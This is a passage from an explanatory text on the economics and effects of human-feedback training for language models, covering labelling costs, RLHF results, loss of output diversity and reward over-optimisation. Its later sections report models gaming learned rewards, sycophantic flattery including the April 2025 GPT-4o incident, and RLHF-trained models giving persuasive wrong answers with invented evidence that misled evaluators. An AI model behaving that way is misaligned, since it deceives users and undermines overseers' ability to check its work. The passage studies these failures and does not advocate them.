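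Comparing all labelling with all research computing would be fairer. If final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of research computing, the range that Denain and Wu found, then labelling that costs 3.1 times as much as final runs costs between 0.3 and 0.7 times as much as all research computing. OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, almost six times the $870 million that Bloomberg reported as Scale AI's revenue for that year. Human data was a major cost for frontier developers in 2024, but it probably cost less than computing.

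Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can hardly be the growth in the labelling companies' total revenue. If they took in $2 billion in 2024, they would have had only $23 million between them in 2023, far too little for a group that includes Scale AI. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. They may have averaged the companies' separate growth rates, which would give Mercor's jump from almost nothing as much weight as a large company's growth.

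Their two case studies support a narrower claim. The developers of MiniMax-M1 spent about $500,000 on computing for reinforcement learning and used roughly 140,000 training problems. At an assumed $100 each, the problems would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, the computing cost $360, while 600 examples at the same assumed price would cost $60,000.

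The $100 price could be much lower without changing the result, since data would cost more than computing at any price above $3.57 per problem in the first case and 60 cents in the second. Whether anyone paid for new human work matters much more, because developers can also take problems from existing collections or generate them with another model. Both computing figures also leave out the pretraining of the base model. So when a developer starts from an existing model and commissions new expert data, people probably cost more than the final run.

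Recent figures don't overturn this. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025. Mercor's gross revenue from all its customers that year was about $360 million, judging by the growth rate that The Information reported. Including other labour suppliers and other developers would raise both figures.

### The unpaid writing behind pretraining

So far pretraining text has counted as free, because developers pay little or nothing for most of it. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to hire people to write it again. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a word costs about a fifth of a cent. They applied this price to the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

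For every model, paying people to write the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The training cost includes hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. A rough calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives a ratio of over 4,000. At three quarters of a word per token, its 14.8 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words. Writing them would take 6.2 billion hours and cost $24 billion, compared with the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training.

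The price per word is deliberately low. At that price, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. If all pretraining text cost as much per word as an encyclopaedia, the totals would be about 400 times higher.

The totals are also too high for other reasons. No developer would commission 11 trillion words at these prices, and much of the web consists of near-copies and junk that nobody would pay to replace. Many models also learn from the same pages, so charging the full cost to each model counts the same hours of writing many times. Replacement cost is a reasonable measure of how much labour went into the text, but a much weaker guide to what developers owe the writers, most of whom had their own reasons for writing and have lost nothing they could sell.

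RLHF takes far less human time than self-supervised training if the time spent writing the training text is counted, but the developer has to organise and pay for RLHF's labour. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which would take 125 million hours to write at 30 words a minute. The rankings for InstructGPT took perhaps 5,500 hours. Self-supervised training needs no labels because people had already written the text for other purposes, without pay from the developer.

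AI developers have also begun to pay for some of the existing writing they train on. Publishers and platforms such as Reddit have signed licensing agreements with them, while other rights holders have sued. Kandpal and Raffel compared the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models with the replacement cost of their training data. That cost exceeded a tenth of revenue at eight of the organisations and exceeded total revenue at three.

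## What human feedback buys

The pretraining loss depends only on how well a model predicts existing text, regardless of whether that text is true, useful or safe. Suppose a summary says that a company's profits "rose", and a model gives that word a probability of 0.5. The word adds 0.69 to the loss whether the model gives the other 0.5 to "increased" or to "fell", even though "fell" would reverse the meaning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason to train on human judgements. Another is that a model trained to match its data has to imitate the bad examples along with the good ones. If a fifth of the summaries in the data contain made-up facts, a model that matches the data perfectly will make up facts in a fifth of its summaries.

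Developers can restrict training to good demonstrations, but somebody has to produce them. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, but nobody can easily show a simulated one-legged robot how to move its joints to do one.

### The founding experiments

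The researchers made the 900 comparisons for the backflip themselves, in less than an hour. They used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in a racing game to stay level with other cars. These tasks had no official score, so the evidence for success is the researchers' own assessment and videos.

Christiano and colleagues also ran a more objective test on eight simulated robot tasks whose reward formulas they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On one task, human judgements worked better than ones computed from the formula, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first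 level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

Stiennon and colleagues studied a task where quality is more subjective, summarising Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the smaller policy would therefore beat the larger supervised model about 67% of the time.

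The human-written summaries were fairly easy to beat, since they were the short versions that users had added to their own posts. But the supervised model had learned by imitating those same summaries, while feedback allowed the policy to improve on them. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries, although its own summarisation training had used only Reddit posts.

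### Feedback in place of a larger model

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured this by counting how often labellers preferred each model's responses to those of a third model, a 175-billion-parameter version trained only on demonstrations. The small InstructGPT scored higher even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

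GPT-3 has 135 times as many parameters as the small InstructGPT, so for these prompts and raters, human feedback helped more than a 135-fold increase in model size. The developer pays for the feedback once, but the smaller model saves computation every time someone uses it. At two operations per parameter, GPT-3 needs 350 billion operations to generate a token and the small InstructGPT needs 2.6 billion.

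This exchange rate comes from a single measurement, so it can't predict how much twice as many labels would help. It also combines the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time and GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those win rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so adding examples to the prompt closes roughly half the gap. InstructGPT also beat the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, so the comparisons added something that the demonstrations had not.

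Human feedback does not make up for a smaller model on every task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove specified offensive words from a sentence, and model size mattered far more than feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters, which may not be the same one that Ouyang and colleagues tested, succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the largest GPT-3. Feedback did not help at the largest size either, where InstructGPT scored 35.6%.

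About 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% involved classification or question answering. InstructGPT's win rates therefore mainly reflect tasks where tone, format and attention to the request matter a lot. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, but OpenAI had hired both groups, and its customers were not typical of language model users in general.

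Human feedback also reduced fabrication. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The effect on toxicity depended on the prompt. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked for respectful text, about as many without that request, and far more when asked for toxic text. Human feedback had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

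### Whether a thousand examples are enough

If feedback mainly teaches a model how to present what it already knows, a cheaper method might work as well. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good responses, without reinforcement learning or preference comparisons. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

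These percentages include ties, so they are higher than LIMA's win rates. LIMA and the models it was compared with also started from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Human preferences also influenced LIMA's training data, because Zhou and colleagues used readers' votes to select 550 of the 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange and a Reddit writing forum. LIMA was weaker on safety, responding safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

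Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt containing general instructions and three carefully styled examples. On their tests, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which also had RLHF.

They also measured how much the later training had changed the models' choice of words. For each token in a response from the chat version of a Llama 2 model, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked which token it ranked first. The two models agreed on 77.7% of tokens, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three for 92.2%. The larger differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

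This method understates the effect of training because the base model always continues from text that the chat model has written. If the chat model opens with an apology, the base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal, though it might never have started one itself. In a 200-token response, changing 6% of the tokens still means 12 changes, and a single change can turn an answer into a refusal.

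*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that prompts can get base models to give answers much like those of aligned models, but this finding has a similar problem. The prompts included examples and rough hints about the content of the desired answer. The base model could evidently produce such answers, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't supply the hints.

The evidence against the hypothesis comes mainly from tasks with right answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the LIMA version's answers better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's better 0.24% of the time. About 100 examples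 were enough to fix most errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving with more data.

The judge's preference for wrong answers in a friendly style is a reason to be cautious about the win rates in LIMA and in the RLHF experiments. The experiment shows that training after pretraining can improve reasoning, but it used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show that human comparisons do so.

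### Ability and access to ability

Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model, reaches a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of new weights. If a short program is enough, the model already holds most of the information the task requires.

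Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, so the reported lengths are upper limits. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo3-32B on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without an added program, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best score after pretraining was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

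Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. Both models they tested in this way had seen GSM8K training problems during post-training, which could explain some of the difference. Their definition also leaves out the work of finding the program. A four-digit code contains only about 13 bits, but somebody who doesn't know it may need thousands of attempts. Similarly, a developer may need many human judgements to find a small change that makes a model helpful.

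Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which defined superficial changes as those achievable by training only the model's output layer. Such changes were enough for safety and for reducing toxic language, but left a gap on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer needs longer programs and gives worse results than other methods, so it is a poor test of how much a small change can achieve.

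A more practical way to separate ability from access is to compare a model's success rate on the first attempt with its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Given 16 attempts at each, it has a 97% chance of solving that problem at least once. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 20% to 50%, but its average over 16 attempts falls from 97% to 50%.

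*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised first-attempt success but lowered success over many attempts. The trained model also had more problems it could not solve at all than a model fine-tuned on outside solutions. RLHF may well have a similar effect because it also reinforces responses the policy already gives, but the experiment didn't test human preferences. This trade-off is good for most users, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice wants one good answer and may not be able to pick the best of 16.

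### New inputs and less varied output

Users constantly ask things that no labeller anticipated, so the gains have to carry over to new kinds of prompt. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models. The researchers trained summarisers on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models on two new sets of instructions, and the harder set combined several steps in each request. GPT-4 judged the responses.

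RLHF did better on both familiar and new inputs. But a model that starts ahead can stay ahead without generalising any better, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's performance dropped on new inputs. The drops were similar for news articles and the easier instructions, but RLHF's drop was much smaller on the multi-step instructions.

Later work suggests that much of supervised training's disadvantage comes from its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised training could match or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the prompts varied and the demonstrations included reasoning. Models trained on a single fixed prompt had overfit to its wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a theoretical model, where supervised training generalises to new problems if the methods they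 need are common enough in the training data. Neither result concerns human preferences directly, but they suggest that a developer who can obtain varied, high-quality demonstrations has less to gain from RLHF.

RLHF also made the output less varied. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured differences in wording and meaning. On both measures, the RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's. A third measure, which counted contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, though the measures are less suited to long responses.

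The formula for the optimal policy shows how a mild preference can remove variety. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms, and the reference model uses both equally often. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the optimal policy uses the favourite 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1 the figure rises to 98.3%, and with β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, to 99.97%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this result for two outcomes.

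A larger KL penalty should therefore preserve more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety further, along with performance. This may be because their trained policies were far from the theoretical optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. If two answers are equally good, always giving the same one earns as much reward as alternating. The policy learns only from answers it samples, so an answer it happens to sample more often also gets more reinforcement.

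Other studies have found similar losses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews evidence that aligned models from many families give very similar outputs, and cites a study in which DPO caused the steepest drop in diversity. It also cites work showing that preference-trained models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs, so some of the lost variety consists of bad answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers another partly benign explanation. A base model might recommend solar power in one response and wind power in another, while an aligned model lists both every time. The aligned model's responses vary less, but each gives the user more information.

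Collapse isn't inevitable, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce text that is more varied than the human text it should resemble, and that further supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. For a developer who needs many different stories or test cases, supervised fine-tuning may be a better last step than more preference training.

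### Judgements that no program can check

Human preferences remain most useful where there is no correct answer to compare with. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Tülu 3 fits this description, since Lambert reports that its preference stage greatly increased scores on chat tests and also improved other skills.

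This is evidence that preferences are valuable, but not necessarily that people must supply them, because language models can supply them too. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on 78% of a small set of comparisons, while crowd workers agreed with one another on 82%. On ordinary prompts, a person may therefore add little to an automated judge. GPT-4o's preference for wrong mathematical answers shows that such judges can fail badly, but a program that checks the answer would correct that mistake more cheaply than a person. We can only find out whether an automated judge is right about a joke or a short story by asking readers.

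Asking people is most useful when they disagree about values, because a developer needs to know how they disagree. Standard RLHF makes poor use of this information. If 60% of people favour one answer to a divisive question, the same calculation as for synonyms shows that the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. Both approaches require a developer to record who preferred which answer, which a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons doesn't use.

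## Failures that come with a learned stand-in for judgement

RLHF works only as well as the reward model's scores match how people would rate the answers. In pretraining, a lower loss on unseen text means better prediction, even when the text is false. In RLHF, training can raise the reward model's score while the answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

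### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the labellers. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, defined the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

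They optimised in two ways, PPO and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and writes n responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper bound. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these formulas:

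best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty. The best-of-n formula has slope α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration.

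| Responses per prompt (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Beyond 147 responses, the developer pays for more computing and gets worse answers. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

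Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to systematic errors on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Random errors in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge". So the gold model is also an imperfect judge of riddles, and the experiment measures drift from that larger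 reward model rather than from people. But Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges when they optimised summaries too strongly.

DPO has the problem too, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and similar methods.

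### Ways to move the peak

Larger reward models help, but they need more computing for every rollout they score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. A larger policy made little difference, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty acted only like stopping training earlier.

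More comparisons also help, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The best achievable reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in comparisons added slightly less than the one before. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or √M clearly did not fit.

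They explain this with a simple model in which responses have normally distributed rewards. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of N random draws grows only as √(log N). The theory also suggests increasing optimisation, measured by KL divergence, in proportion to log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-n sampling.

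Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the scores of responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Even with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, performance did not decline in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. PPO also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. With a single reward model, it needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

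Ensembles did less well on real human comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. The artificial label errors in the experiments by Coste and colleagues were random, so they could not cause the same systematic error in all five models. That probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

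In the earlier PPO example with equal-sized models, using five reward models instead of one raises the arithmetic per token from 20N to 28N and adds 0.56 terabytes of memory. Pretraining each reward model separately would take far more compute. Ensembles also don't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Gleave and Irving in which requesting labels for examples where the ensemble was uncertain did no better than choosing examples at random.

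Developers can also collect fresh labels on the improved policy's responses. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, a third round would add another 0.41βd, and a fourth another 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold reward model. In the first round, the true reward fell below its starting level at high KL divergence. By the fourth it stayed positive, though gains had flattened after three rounds and slight over-optimisation remained. The most reliable method kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. With this method, each round repeats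 almost everything after supervised fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues assumed continuous training, so the restarts don't test their formula directly.

### Labellers' mistakes and biases

The over-optimisation experiments mostly treat the gold labels as correct apart from random errors. Real labellers also make systematic mistakes, and a reward model that fit their labels perfectly would reproduce those mistakes.

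One such bias leads to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Labellers may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation increases sycophancy when responses that agree with the user are over-represented among those with high rewards.

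A small bias in labellers' preferences can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose labellers prefer agreement with a false belief 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2, and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the policy agrees about 65% of the time.

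Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user to 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model more or less willing to correct people, depending on which responses the reward model scores higher.

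Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would bring agreement back to 20%, the level before RLHF. The developer needs a program that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, and the policy can learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

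People can also accept a wrong answer because the argument for it is convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each computer program. RLHF increased the share of answers that the evaluators approved but barely changed the share that were correct.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
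|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators wrote.

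Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original set-up. The reward models for the passage task never saw the passages. The policy saw such short extracts that it lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. Under those conditions, training could reward persuasive arguments but not correct answers. Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

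They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The human results still show that time-limited evaluators can become worse at spotting a model's errors after RLHF, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and reward model have the information they need.

Giving evaluators more time is an obvious but expensive remedy. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes 15 minutes, five times the limit in the experiment.

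### Length and style

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even from sound judgements. Suppose labellers prefer 150-word answers to 50-word answers because the longer ones contain more useful detail. If length and detail always rise together in the data, a reward model that scores length can fit the judgements as well as one that scores detail. Reinforcement learning may then produce 1,000-word answers full of padding, which labellers would have rejected if they had been shown any.

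Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisers trained for quality became too wordy, while those trained for factual consistency became too brief. They also found that assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Ensembles of reward models didn't prevent these problems, because all the members gave the same features high scores.

The experiments also show why ordinary tests of a reward model can miss the problem. Models trained with different random seeds had almost the same accuracy on familiar comparisons, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best.

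A developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, but this also penalises answers that need to be long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and distance from the reference model but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Labelling more pairs in which the longer answer is worse would address the cause, but it takes more human work and the developer has to know about the bias in advance.

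### One score for people who disagree

Coste and colleagues simulated disagreement between labellers by flipping labels at random, which treats all disagreement as error. But some disagreement reflects different needs and values, and more accurate labelling wouldn't remove it.

Suppose a third of users rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and one with sources third. Another third rank them detailed, sources, brief, and the rest rank them sources, brief, detailed. Brief then beats detailed, detailed beats sources, and sources beats brief, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Every user has a clear favourite, but the rewards don't reflect these preferences, and buying more labels doesn't change that.

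Real disagreements are rarely so symmetrical, and the majority's taste usually wins. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. A separate reward model for each group would preserve its preferences, but five groups would need up to five times as many labels for the same accuracy. The developer would also have to decide which group's model to apply to each user.

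### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

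OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

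The explanation fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. It is evidence mainly about user ratings, and less about RLHF with paid labellers.

Several checks failed to stop the release. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

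The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users tend to approve of flattery, they will do so in the trial as well as in the training data. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule allowing it to outweigh good numbers.

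OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. These checks take staff time and will sometimes delay a harmless update.

### Losses from what pretraining taught

Reinforcement learning can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this drop an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining updates into PPO reduced the drop on all the affected benchmarks and worked better than a larger KL penalty, but some gaps remained. The method used eight pretraining examples for every rollout, so the developer has to keep the old data and pay for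 extra training.

Learning from human feedback can also worsen a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the average gap between probability and accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after reinforcement learning.

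In theory, a small KL penalty can distort a model's probabilities, just as it made the choice between two synonyms almost certain. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and people prefer the first 70% of the time, the optimal policy with a penalty of 0.1 gives the first answer a probability of 99.99%. The answer's log-odds are 11 times larger than before, so dividing them by 11 restores the original 70%.

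Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that a single adjustment of this kind corrected most of the miscalibration in their RLHF models. Choosing the adjustment takes a set of questions with known answers, and the adjustment does not make the model's written statements of confidence more accurate.

RLHF also reduces the variety of a model's output. A developer can keep the supervised model for tasks that need variety, but must then maintain and test a second model.

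### The cost of checking

Models trained without human feedback also have serious failures. GPT-3 made up information more often than InstructGPT did, and pretrained models repeat abuse found in their training text. Replacing the learned reward with a program doesn't solve the problem of exploitation, because policies also exploit gaps in programmed checks.

Progress is more expensive to measure in RLHF than in pretraining. During pretraining, a program can compute the loss on unseen text as often as the developer likes. In RLHF, the developer can't detect the reward model's errors from its own scores and needs evidence from outside the training loop. New human comparisons of the policy's latest responses show whether the reward model still scores them accurately. Judgements from raters who supplied no training labels can show whether the policy has merely learned one group's tastes. To detect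 errors that nearly all raters share, the developer needs behaviour tests with known answers, such as questions that contain a false belief.

Detecting a 55% win rate takes 780 comparisons. At five minutes each, that is 65 hours of work, or 650 hours for ten versions of the policy. Those 650 hours are about 12% of the 5,500 hours estimated earlier for InstructGPT's training labels, and they don't include writing behaviour tests or reading the responses for problems that no test covers.

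## Replacing people with automated feedback

Developers can avoid much of the human work in RLHF by automating the reward. A language model can judge responses, a program can check answers, and ordinary text can supply its own targets. People still have to decide what counts as a good response and make sure the automated reward measures it.

### Model judges and constitutions

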